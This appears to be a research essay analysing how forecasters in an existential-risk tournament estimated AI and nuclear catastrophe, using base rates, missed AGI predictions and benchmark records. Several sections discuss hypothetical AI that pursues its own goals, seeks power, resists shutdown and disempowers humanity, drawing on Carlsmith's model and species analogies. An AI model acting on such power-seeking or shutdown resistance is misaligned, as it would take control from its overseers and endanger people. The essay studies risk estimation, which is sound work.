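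On the other side, some members of team 337 worried that people would dismiss the threat because it sounds strange, or would be too busy with personal risks such as cancer and car accidents to prepare for a collective one. Team 344 argued that safety research wasn't keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It cited a forecasting contest in which progress on the only benchmark somewhat related to safety was slower than people had predicted, though it admitted this was an isolated data point.

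Regulation often follows an accident, so the argument that regulation will catch up with AI is strongest if the early accidents are small. A country can tighten its rules after a reactor fire or a laboratory leak. But team 336 warned that with sufficiently powerful AI "we may not get many chances" if the first attempt goes wrong. The argument therefore supports a low forecast for people who expect AI to improve gradually and fail in minor ways first, but it is much weaker for people who expect a sudden jump.

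Forecasters' readings of nuclear history may also reflect a more general outlook. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, possibly because people differ in how fragile they think the world is or in how well they think regulators usually respond. If he is right, how forecasters read nuclear history may depend on how optimistic they already are, and the history may do little to change their outlook.

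### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear catastrophe

Forecasters were far more explicit about base rates when they discussed nuclear war itself. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the most common base rate was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humans. Some forecasters instead counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they counted the two bombings separately. Others seem to have excluded the Second World War as an exception, which gave a count of zero. One team said such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

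Starting from 77 years without a catastrophe, the rule of succession gives this chance of one by 2100:

78 / (77 + 78 + 1) = 50%

The superforecasters' median was 4%. The same formula gives 4% only after about 1,870 quiet years. The superforecasters must have started with a much lower estimate than the formula does, or adjusted its result far downward.

The next table shows how much the result depends on the starting assumption. The second row uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives extra weight to yearly chances close to 0 or 1. The third uses an imaginary forecaster's prior, which has a mean yearly chance of about 1 in 1,800.

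| Starting assumption | Chance over 78 years, with no record | After 77 quiet years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every yearly chance equally likely | 98.7% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior | 93.6% | 29% |
| Yearly chance averages 1 in 1,800 | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The imaginary forecaster learns almost nothing from 77 years of peace, because they expected peace. The first two learn a lot, but they started with estimates that hardly anyone would defend, and they still disagree afterwards. Some participants used the rule of three, which sets an upper bound on the yearly chance of an event by dividing 3 by the number of years without one. For 77 years, that bound is 3.9% a year, which compounds to about 95% over 78 years, so it rules out very little.

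Near misses are one way to get more evidence from a short historical record. Forecasters with higher estimates gave more weight to incidents such as the Cuban missile crisis, and some tried to count the incidents and give each a chance of ending in war. The results depend heavily on these judgments. In an invented example, a person who counts ten near misses and gives each a 5% chance would conclude that there was a 40% chance of at least one war, while a person who counts three and gives each a 1% chance would conclude that there was a 3% chance. One team called such adjustments "very subjective", and some of the relevant incidents may still be classified. Counting near misses for AI, including the incidents of 2026, would involve the same difficulty.

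### Whether superforecasters saw AI as another nuclear weapon

Superforecasters' forecasts for AI had a different shape from their forecasts for weapons of mass destruction, which suggests that they didn't treat AI as just another such weapon.

| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
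| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The order of the two risks reverses between catastrophe and extinction. Dividing the extinction forecast for 2100 by the catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to finish everyone off. It comes to about 1 in 54 for nuclear weapons and 1 in 6 for AI. With the nuclear ratio, their forecast for extinction from AI would have been about 0.04%, a tenth of what it was. (A ratio of two medians needn't match any individual's view, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to come from that alone.)

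The forecasts for different dates support the same conclusion. The medians for nuclear catastrophe all imply a risk of between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000 per year, as they would for a steady hazard that already exists. The medians for AI catastrophe rise more than 200-fold between 2030 and 2100, with the same late rise as the medians for AI extinction. The nuclear extinction forecasts fit a steady hazard less well, since they rise 74-fold. Superforecasters expected the world's stock of warheads to grow only from 12,700 in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040, which is much too little to explain that rise. People may find it hard to be consistent about such small probabilities.

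Superforecasters probably didn't copy their AI forecasts from their nuclear ones, but they may still have used nuclear weapons as a standard for what counts as a serious danger. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to divide $50 billion among risks in an imaginary world where nobody was spending anything to prevent catastrophes. Superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. When asked about an extra $10,000 on top of existing spending, they put AI first.

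The nuclear forecasts also show that a shared history narrows disagreement about catastrophe, but hardly at all about extinction. The 13 nuclear experts gave median forecasts of 8% for nuclear catastrophe and 0.55% for nuclear extinction by 2100. Their catastrophe figure was only twice the superforecasters', whereas the AI experts' figure for AI catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters'. For extinction, the nuclear experts' figure was more than seven times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups disagreed less about the chance of nuclear war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Because no nuclear winter has ever happened, forecasters can't use the historical record to settle how bad one would be.

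Even the agreement about catastrophe may not be reliable. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* describes a later survey in which 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, FRI's summary of the results, gives the experts' estimate as 5% and the superforecasters' as 1%, although both groups had the same history to look at.

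The superforecasters' 1% is also lower than the 1.83% that the tournament's superforecasters gave for an event killing 10% of humans by 2050, even though such an event would have to kill about 80 times as many people. The five extra years can't explain this mismatch. The two groups were different samples answering different questions, but the mismatch is still a reason not to give much weight to a twofold difference between forecasts.

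### Which technologies count

Nuclear weapons belong to a wider class of inventions that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to calculate a base rate for this class. The paper came out after the tournament, so no participant could have relied on it, but it shows the kind of estimate the class leads to.

Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. None of them caused extinction. With the Jeffreys prior, N harmless inventions give this chance that the next one is fatal:

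1 / (2 + 2N)

The results then depend on N. The table gives his results for extinction within 50 years of an invention. The second column is calculated backwards from his formula. The last column gives the highest average risk such inventions could carry while leaving at least a 1-in-100 chance of the record so far.

| Way of counting | Implied N | Chance of extinction | Highest rate not ruled out |
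| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each threatening invention | about 80 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Each distinct category of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Estimate based on today's emerging technologies | about 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

For the last row, Freitas-Groff calculated the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used it to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed equally threatening. The estimate can change tenfold depending on subjective choices about how to count inventions, such as whether dynamite and the hydrogen bomb are two inventions or two versions of one.

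These figures assume that the invention exists, so they are best compared with forecasts that assume the same. In the postmortem survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%, both within the range from 0.6% to 6.3%. A superforecaster and an expert could therefore agree that AI belongs among threatening inventions and use the same formula, but each arrive at their own group's figure by counting differently.

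Freitas-Groff thinks the estimates are probably too high because they start from even odds and leave out everything else, including humanity's long survival. He also says this is perhaps the class that superhuman AI most obviously fits.

That is true if AI remains a tool. Dynamite and hydrogen bombs do nothing until somebody uses them, and the people who use them usually want to survive. An AI that pursued its own goals might not need humans to survive, and it could respond when people tried to stop it. Among the older dangers, pathogens are the most similar to such an AI because they spread and evolve without anyone's help, but they can't anticipate a vaccine and plan around it.

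A forecaster who thinks this difference is decisive has to remove every earlier invention from the list. N is then zero, and the formula gives its prior of 50%.

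## Missed predictions in the history of AI

Some teams argued for lower forecasts by citing past predictions about AI rather than past disasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes several of them. Team 337 wrote that AI had missed predicted milestones before. Team 336 cited bold claims that AGI was near, such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which hadn't come true. Team 340 thought AI experts and enthusiasts had often been extremely optimistic about how soon AI would arrive. Team 342 wanted to give less weight to people who expect AGI soon, because the field is so uncertain and lacks real experts.

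McCluskey's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), his account of taking part, gives some direct evidence that superforecasters used this class. He recalls that many of them suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a big mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the person came to think that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants, so "many" may not mean most.

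To support a low forecast of catastrophe, the argument needs three premises:

1. Past forecasts of advanced AI named dates that were too early.
2. Current forecasts are of the same kind, so advanced AI will probably arrive later than they suggest.
3. If advanced AI arrives late, it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

### Whether past forecasts came too early

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and their predictions looked no different from the non-experts'.

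AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, reports that people who made public statements about AI predicted earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. It also finds that the six predictions from before 1980 were probably sooner, as a group, than later ones, but six predictions are very little evidence about the field's early years. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the 1970s covered about ten times as many people, and most of them apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, which proved correct. Some people in those years did expect AI soon, but they may have been unusually willing to say so publicly.

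The record is also biased, because as long as AGI doesn't exist, a dated forecast can fail only by being too early. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AGI would arrive by 1995 was wrong, but nobody can yet refute someone who predicted 2150. Every date that had failed by 2022 was therefore too early, and would have been even if forecasters as a group had no bias. A fair base rate would have to include the predictions whose dates had not yet passed.

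Team 336 used Kurzweil as an example of failure, though his best-known date for human-level AI, 2029, was still seven years away. Team 337 was more careful, linking to his predictions for technology in 2019 and adding that past predictions hadn't always been too optimistic. Team 341 cited him in support of early dates, as someone who had spent a lot of time studying the question.

A forecaster who counts only enthusiasts' mistakes will find only predictions that overestimated AI, so it also matters whether the class includes predictions by skeptics. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyzes five cases. Two are Kurzweil's predictions and those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. Two others are the arguments of the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle that AI had fundamental limits.

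The premise is probably true of prominent public predictions, but the evidence that experts in general expected AI too early is much weaker.

### Whether current forecasts are the same kind of forecast

Armstrong and Sotala found that expert predictions were indistinguishable from past failed predictions, which gives some support for treating new predictions like old ones. McCluskey says he can easily understand how someone who follows AI through news headlines would see 75 years of hype, with AI always about 30 years away. He thinks the industry had made an unusual switch from overstating its progress to understating it, but admits that in 2022 he had little evidence he could put into words.

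Surveys of AI researchers don't fit well with the idea that AI is always 30 years away, because the expected wait has shortened. Team 341 noted that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, 45 years away, while those surveyed in 2022 gave the same chance by 2059, 37 years away. The team described this as a timeline that had become eight years shorter, but six of those years are the time between the surveys. The researchers' date moved only two years earlier, though this stability doesn't make the date right.

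Team 341 reported that the forecast date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had moved 15 years closer in a matter of months, after a string of impressive new models. Some members took this as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Others gave more weight to the longer history of AI, in which excitement about recent results had misled people before.

Much of this dispute was about scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Team 343 said early dates looked more credible because of the growing popularity of the hypothesis that scaling is enough to build AGI without further theoretical breakthroughs. Team 336 noted that Gato, a DeepMind model, had shown that one system could handle diverse tasks. But some members of team 337 called current research a dead end for AGI, and team 340 thought AGI would require at least one paradigm shift and probably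 a few. Team 341 pointed out that most human behavior hasn't been digitized, so most problems would have no training data.

Team 343 also used the history of AI methods as a reference class. Earlier methods had greatly expanded what AI could do, then reached their limits. Growth that will level off can look exponential at first, and nobody can tell from the early part of the curve where it will flatten. This is a better argument than a list of missed dates because it gives a reason the old forecasts failed. It still can't show that deep learning was near its limit in 2022, since the same warning would have applied at every earlier stage.

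Most members of team 336 expected slower progress but admitted that they might be drastically underestimating near-term advances. They thought scaling would probably run into obstacles it couldn't overcome, but saw a fair chance that they were wrong. Earlier missed predictions can't show whether scaling is enough. If it is, forecasters in 2022 had a working method that their predecessors lacked, and the old failures were a poor guide.

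### Benchmarks that AI passed early

Other forecasters cited cases in which people had underestimated AI. Team 343 wrote that machine learning had recently reached milestones sooner than expected. Team 344 cited a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. In August 2021, a machine-learning research group asked the platform's forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmark tests each June from 2022 to 2025. The following table gives the first year's results, from *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

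| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The contest's organizer was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, but AI passed 50% three years early. The forecasters had considered the actual results on both MATH and MMLU very unlikely. The image test is evidently the safety-related benchmark that team 344 mentioned.

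The forecasters may have done badly partly because Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty they could express. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance this explained his miss on MMLU, but he was 90% sure he would have missed the MATH result anyway. The organizer had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with a tool that didn't have those limits. The score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

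Still, this record covers only four tests and a single year, and large language models drove the progress on both MATH and MMLU, so the two surprises aren't independent. The MATH result also came out on the day the forecasts resolved, and the forecasters would have looked much better if it had come out a day later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that a later group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, so forecasters don't always underestimate progress on benchmarks.

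A commenter on the contest's results suggested that a better reference class for MATH would be how quickly scores rise after researchers publish a new benchmark. Scores on LAMBADA, a language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter admitted thinking of this only afterwards.

### Why the two records point in opposite directions

People can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI too early. A benchmark is one fixed task that researchers can work on directly, and scores may jump once a model masters a basic skill that many of the problems require. AGI requires every important ability, including some that nobody has thought to test.

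In an invented example, AGI requires ten abilities, each with an independent 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The chance that all ten arrive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A forecaster who thinks of only three of them, and gives each an 80% chance, will put the chance of AGI at 0.8³, or about 51%. This forecast is too high because it leaves out seven abilities, even though it underestimates the chance of each of the other three.

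The two kinds of forecast also differ in how they can be shown wrong. A benchmark forecast predicts a score on a fixed date, and the actual score can turn out higher or lower. Until AGI arrives, the only AGI forecasts that can be shown wrong are those that predicted it too early.

Team 343 accepted both records. It wrote that AI in specific domains was progressing much faster than many experts had predicted, but that this "is not the same as AGI". FRI's report, as quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, supports the idea that the groups disagreed more about what progress meant than about its speed. Superforecasters and experts forecast similar results on three AI benchmarks for 2030, and FRI concluded that superforecasters' doubts about AI risk didn't come mainly from expecting technical progress to slow. McCluskey suspects that much of the dispute was over whether rising scores reflected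 growing general intelligence or only skill at narrow tasks.

### When the forecasters expected AGI

The tournament asked about advanced AI in two ways. One question asked when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, would affirm that AGI exists. If he made no clear statement, a panel of experts would guess what he would say. The other asked for the date of the first publicly known system that could do all of the following:

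- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it
- answer questions well across diverse fields
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

The postmortem survey added questions about "transformative AI" and about AGI that could fully replace human labor or bring an equally profound change. It defined transformative AI by a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak.

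| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Date of advanced AI (90% interval) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| AGI by 2070, postmortem survey | 13% | 20% |
| Growth above 15% by 2070, postmortem survey | 3.8% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100, postmortem survey | 3% | 5% |

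Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine gave a date for advanced AI, so one or two people could have moved those medians a lot. The postmortem survey had 23 AI experts and 78 superforecasters, but it offered no reward for accuracy.

The answers are also hard to reconcile, so small differences between these forecasts mean little. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They may have thought the survey's definition was much more demanding. Differing definitions can't explain the last two rows, where the AI experts gave a 15% chance to rapid growth by 2070 and a 5% chance to the same thing by 2100. Hadshar also notes that about 26% of superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

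### Late arrival and danger

Expecting AGI later is a reason to lower a forecast of AI catastrophe by a fixed date, but even a long delay could leave AGI arriving before 2100. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 starts with the typical prediction that AI is 15 to 25 years away, then triples the wait because past predictions failed. The forecaster would still expect AGI between 2067 and 2097.

Team 337 similarly wrote that predictions tend to be wildly optimistic, and it used this to support low forecasts on the Bostrom question of nearly 0% by 2030 and 15–40% by 2050. Its forecast for 2100 was around 70%.

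A forecaster could also derive a base rate from the number of years people have tried and failed to build AGI. Team 341 put this at about 75 years. The rule of succession then gives a 78/154, or about 51%, chance that AGI arrives by 2100, though the result depends heavily on the rule's starting assumption. Team 341 cited a lower estimate of 20% by 2100 from a method called semi-informative priors, which relies mainly on how long people have been trying to build AGI. The superforecasters' estimate of 74.8% is higher than both, so they must have given considerable weight to something besides past failure.

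The groups also disagree much less about when AGI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. For 2100, the experts' forecast on the Bostrom question is 1.2 times the superforecasters', while their forecast of extinction from AI is about eight times as high. For 2050, the ratios are 2.2 and 37. Timing may matter somewhat more than these ratios suggest, because an earlier arrival would leave more years for something to go wrong. But even assuming that AGI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction by 2100 was only 1%.

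A history of missed dates provides almost no evidence about what AGI would do once it existed, though it might hurt the credibility of particular people. Two members of team 342 gave little weight to the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, partly because of his record of incorrect predictions. That record is a reason to trust his judgment less, but someone who is wrong about when a technology will arrive can still be right that it is dangerous.

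McCluskey describes a related argument that does concern AI's effects. Skeptics recalled that the internet and other technologies had done less for economic growth than people predicted, and inferred that those who predict the largest effects from a new technology tend to be wrong. This is a reasonable argument against forecasts of 15% growth, but it is weaker against forecasts of catastrophe, because a technology such as nuclear weapons can be extremely dangerous without making anyone much richer.

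## Growth trends, more capable species and published risk estimates

Forecasters who argued for higher risk also used history. Some assumed that computing power would keep growing as it had for decades. Others relied on earlier estimates of AI risk, in effect using expert opinion as a reference class. But their most detailed arguments were causal models of how an AI might come to resist or outmaneuver people, which don't depend on past cases.

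Team 341's rationale attributes its argument about resistance to shutdown to the team's AI expert. For the other arguments, the link to experts is again inferred from the medians.

### Trends in computing and AI's abilities

Some members of team 337 looked at how much data processing had improved over the previous 78 years, the same span as from the tournament to 2100. They thought even a fraction of that improvement would bring far greater processing power within a couple of decades. Team 336's highest plausible forecasts assumed that computing power would keep growing exponentially over the next century, with help from inventions such as quantum computers.

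Other forecasters cited abilities that had surprised researchers. Members of team 343 noted that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could do simple math although nobody had programmed it to. They expected larger systems to keep gaining unplanned abilities and eventually reach general intelligence. A member of team 344 listed PaLM and Minerva, two Google language models, along with AlphaCode, which writes programs, and Imagen, which makes pictures. The forecaster thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of these very unlikely by 2022.

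Team 344 used this as an argument against being sure that AGI is far away, and it is a good one. It is weaker as a base rate because the forecaster picked the examples for being impressive. A fair count would also include abilities that researchers had expected AI to have by 2022 but that it still lacked.

The tournament's question about training efficiency produced the most explicit extrapolation. It asked how much more efficiently researchers would be able to train an image classifier than they had trained AlexNet, an early system. The latest figure, from 2019, was a 44-fold improvement in seven years. Team 340 treated that as the starting point for 2020 and continued the trend:

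44 × 44^(4/7) ≈ 382-fold by 2024

44 × 44^(10/7) ≈ 9,800-fold by 2030

Members of team 337 objected that such growth rates are hard to sustain and usually revert to the mean. Their objection uses rapid growth in general as the reference class instead of this technology's own past. Team 339 gave up on choosing between the two and wrote that "base rate thinking does not help much with this question".

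Neither group fully trusted the trend. A 44-fold gain in seven years is about 0.23 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. In a separate analysis, Hadshar derives yearly rates of 0.09 to 0.2 from the superforecasters' low and high forecasts, and 0.15 to 0.23 from the experts'. So the past rate was above the superforecasters' whole range and at the top of the experts'. (About a third of these experts specialized in neither AI nor existential risk in general.)

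### From a trend to a probability of mass death

A growth trend can help forecasters predict how much computing power AI will have, but they need several other inputs to estimate the probability that AI kills people.

Team 338 guessed that dangerous AI would need 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, at which point AI would contribute enough to its own development to start a feedback loop. If efficiency grew at the AlexNet rate and nothing else improved, reaching that point would take anywhere from about 21 years, for 5 orders of magnitude, to about 64 years, for 15.

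Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a more careful model of this link in May 2023. It estimates how much computation transformative AI would need, then uses trends in spending and efficiency to estimate when developers will reach that amount. Hadshar replaced some of Epoch's inputs with the tournament's forecasts and compared the results with the participants' direct forecasts.

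| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their trend forecasts in Epoch's model | 53% | 65% |
| Their direct answer in the postmortem survey | 3.75% | 16% |

The participants never endorsed the model, which came out after the tournament, and most of its other inputs came from Epoch. Still, the rows differ from each other much more than the groups do. Both groups forecast the trends cautiously, and both must have doubted that such trends would be enough to transform the economy.

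Catastrophe would also require conditions unrelated to growth. The AI would need goals that conflict with human survival, people would have to give it enough access to do harm, and attempts to stop it would have to fail. Team 339 expected people to hand over responsibility to AI for efficiency and convenience. Team 337 argued that control of supply chains would be enough to inflict major harm, citing the disruption during the COVID pandemic. That disruption is a precedent for how the harm might spread, but it did not come close to killing a tenth of humanity.

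In the postmortem survey, participants were asked to assume that transformative AI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters then put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts put it at 3% and 5%. People in both groups could therefore accept that the trend would lead to explosive economic growth and still think that humanity would very probably survive.

### Ants, chimpanzees and megafauna

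The quoted rationales rarely compare AI to a more capable species, though the comparison is common in writing about AI risk. Team 337 wrote that a massively superior AI might see humans as ants, which can be a nuisance but are easily dealt with. It added that an AI would be more likely to control people than to destroy them, because they could be useful. Hadshar lists this passage among the arguments for lower forecasts, along with team 343's comparison of remote peoples to raccoons. Experts may have argued in discussion that cleverer species wipe out others, but these passages don't show that they did.

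*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, describes a fuller version of the argument. In this version, humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees should have been careful if they had been able to choose whether to build humans, so people should be careful about AI for the same reason.

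Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can shape many aspects of the AI they build.

Freitas-Groff turned the analogy into a base rate by counting extinctions, in the same 2023 paper as his count of threatening inventions. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out in the period after humans arrived. He also considered other animals that might count as unusually intelligent. As far as he knew, none of the other great apes or primates had caused extinctions, so he divided the human figures by the number of great apes or primates.

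| Which animals died out | Humans only | Average over great apes | Average over primates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megafauna, by genus | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Megafauna, by species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected for the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The highest figure is about 1,900 times the lowest. The average depends on which mean is used. For the first 50 years after AGI arrives, the arithmetic mean of his estimates for this class is 6.69%, while the geometric mean is 0.52%.

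The choice of column depends on why humans caused so many extinctions. If an AGI would be like a typical clever animal, it makes sense to average over the apes. If humans caused them because they could accumulate technology, gorillas and lemurs don't belong in the class, and the first column is the right one. But humans are then the only case, which isn't enough to estimate how often such a species destroys others.

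Another problem is that the rows treat humanity as a randomly chosen victim. Humans are large and breed slowly, as the megafauna did, but they are far more numerous and can anticipate an attack. Freitas-Groff considers the objection that animals died out for reasons such as hunting and disease, which may not apply to AI. He answers that in all these cases a species expanded without regard to its neighbors, and that an AI could do the same.

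He gives this class more weight than any other but isn't sure whether its estimates are too high or too low. Across all his classes, he finds that AGI would be much more likely to take resources from humans than to exterminate them. His averages are 16–26% for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control and 0.03–4% for the chance of extinction by 2070. Humans who lost resources to AGI in this way would be in a similar position to chimpanzees, which have survived but have little control over their future.

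### The estimates supplied to forecasters

Forecasters who distrusted all these comparisons could start from other people's earlier estimates. The tournament's question materials on AI included seven, which a commenter on Hadshar's summary lists as 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. The median is 5%, whichever value between 0% and 10% is used for the fifth estimate.

The commenter doesn't name the sources. A participant recalled that the materials mentioned Carlsmith's estimate and the 10% given by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. The 0.05% may come from Fodor, whose estimate appears as 0.0005% in Hadshar's table. One of the two figures is probably a mistake, because 0.05% written as a fraction is 0.0005.

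Published estimates are hard to treat as one class because they often refer to different events. Ord's 10% is for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120. Carlsmith's 5% is for a similar outcome by 2070, but only in one type of scenario. The closest match to the tournament's question is a 5% estimate for human extinction by 2100, which Hadshar attributes to Sandberg and Bostrom.

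The class also depends on who counts as an expert. *Existential risk from AI survey results* compares the survey's estimates with ten others, including Ord's and Carlsmith's, and finds them notably higher, though it notes that the questions differed. In a later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. A forecaster should give safety researchers more weight in the first case, but in the second their estimates partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

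### How Carlsmith arrived at 5%

Carlsmith's 5% estimate came from a causal model with six premises. A forecaster who thinks through each premise is taking the inside view, while one who borrows the 5% is using expert opinion. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
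| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Hadshar compares the product of the first four premises, about 14%, with the tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe. But those premises only require a trillion dollars of damage, which AI could cause without killing anyone, while the tournament's definition of catastrophe requires the deaths of 10% of humans. The final 5% estimate doesn't match the tournament's definition of extinction either, because people could lose all their power and stay alive.

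The result is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Raising each of the first five by ten points would make the product 12%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%. Few people could defend their estimate for any of these premises to within ten points. Carlsmith described the 5% estimate as highly unstable and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, the month before the tournament began.

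A forecaster could accept most of Carlsmith's case and still reach a very low estimate. Changing only the fifth premise's probability, from 40% to 3%, lowers the result to 0.38%, the same as the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100. The teams that expected armies to fight back, or thought AI wouldn't control anything dangerous enough, were in effect arguing for a low probability at that step.

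### Whether long chains distort the result

One commenter on Hadshar's summary speculated that a model like Carlsmith's tends to produce answers of around 5% because people can't imagine each step properly, so their estimates for each move toward 50%. The arithmetic makes this plausible, since someone who gives 60% to each of six premises gets 4.7%, whatever the premises are about.

Moderate probabilities make the product much too low if several premises are almost certain, and much too high if one is almost impossible, as a skeptic might say of the fifth premise. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low.

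Multiplying the premises' probabilities is mathematically correct because each is conditional on the earlier premises, so any bias comes from the numbers people supply. Carlsmith discusses this possible bias and includes an appendix on it. Dividing the argument into premises also lets two people see where they disagree, which a single estimate can't do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to separate claims about misaligned goals, power-seeking and disempowerment, each of which could be wrong independently of the others.

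The chain covers only one route to catastrophe, so the total risk from AI could be higher than its result even if every number in it is right. If the format distorted Carlsmith's figure, that wouldn't explain why three other estimates on the list were also exactly 5%.

### Whether the estimates anchored the experts

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The commenter who listed the seven estimates suspected that AI experts were subconsciously afraid to stray far from 5%, while superforecasters were better at resisting anchoring. The commenter added that most of the estimates came from people connected with effective altruism, who might share the same bias. If so, the four matching figures are much weaker evidence than four independent judgments.

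A participant who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% thought anchoring might instead have kept some forecasts down. The participant suggested that many people took the estimates by Ord and Carlsmith as the most extreme respectable view and didn't want to seem even crazier.

Another commenter guessed that the experts resembled the people in the earlier surveys and so began with similar opinions, which hardly changed during the tournament. This commenter did see some deference to published work. About an eighth of the commenter's group had used the structure of Carlsmith's model but put in their own numbers.

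The medians give the anchoring theory only limited support. The experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 is near 5% but clearly below it, and their 12% for catastrophe is well above it. The superforecasters had access to the same materials and settled on much lower figures, so the theory works only if experts were much more easily influenced, which nobody has tested. The experts' forecasts also varied. Five experts who were among the best at predicting other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24% for extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the worried participants in FRI's follow-up study, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. They aren't typical experts, but the 5% figure evidently didn't keep their estimates low.

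To measure the list's effect, FRI would have had to show it to only some participants, chosen at random. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether participants anchored on the published estimates or simply agreed with them. Many of the experts probably knew the estimates before they joined, so removing the list might have changed little.

### Shutdown, self-improvement and few chances

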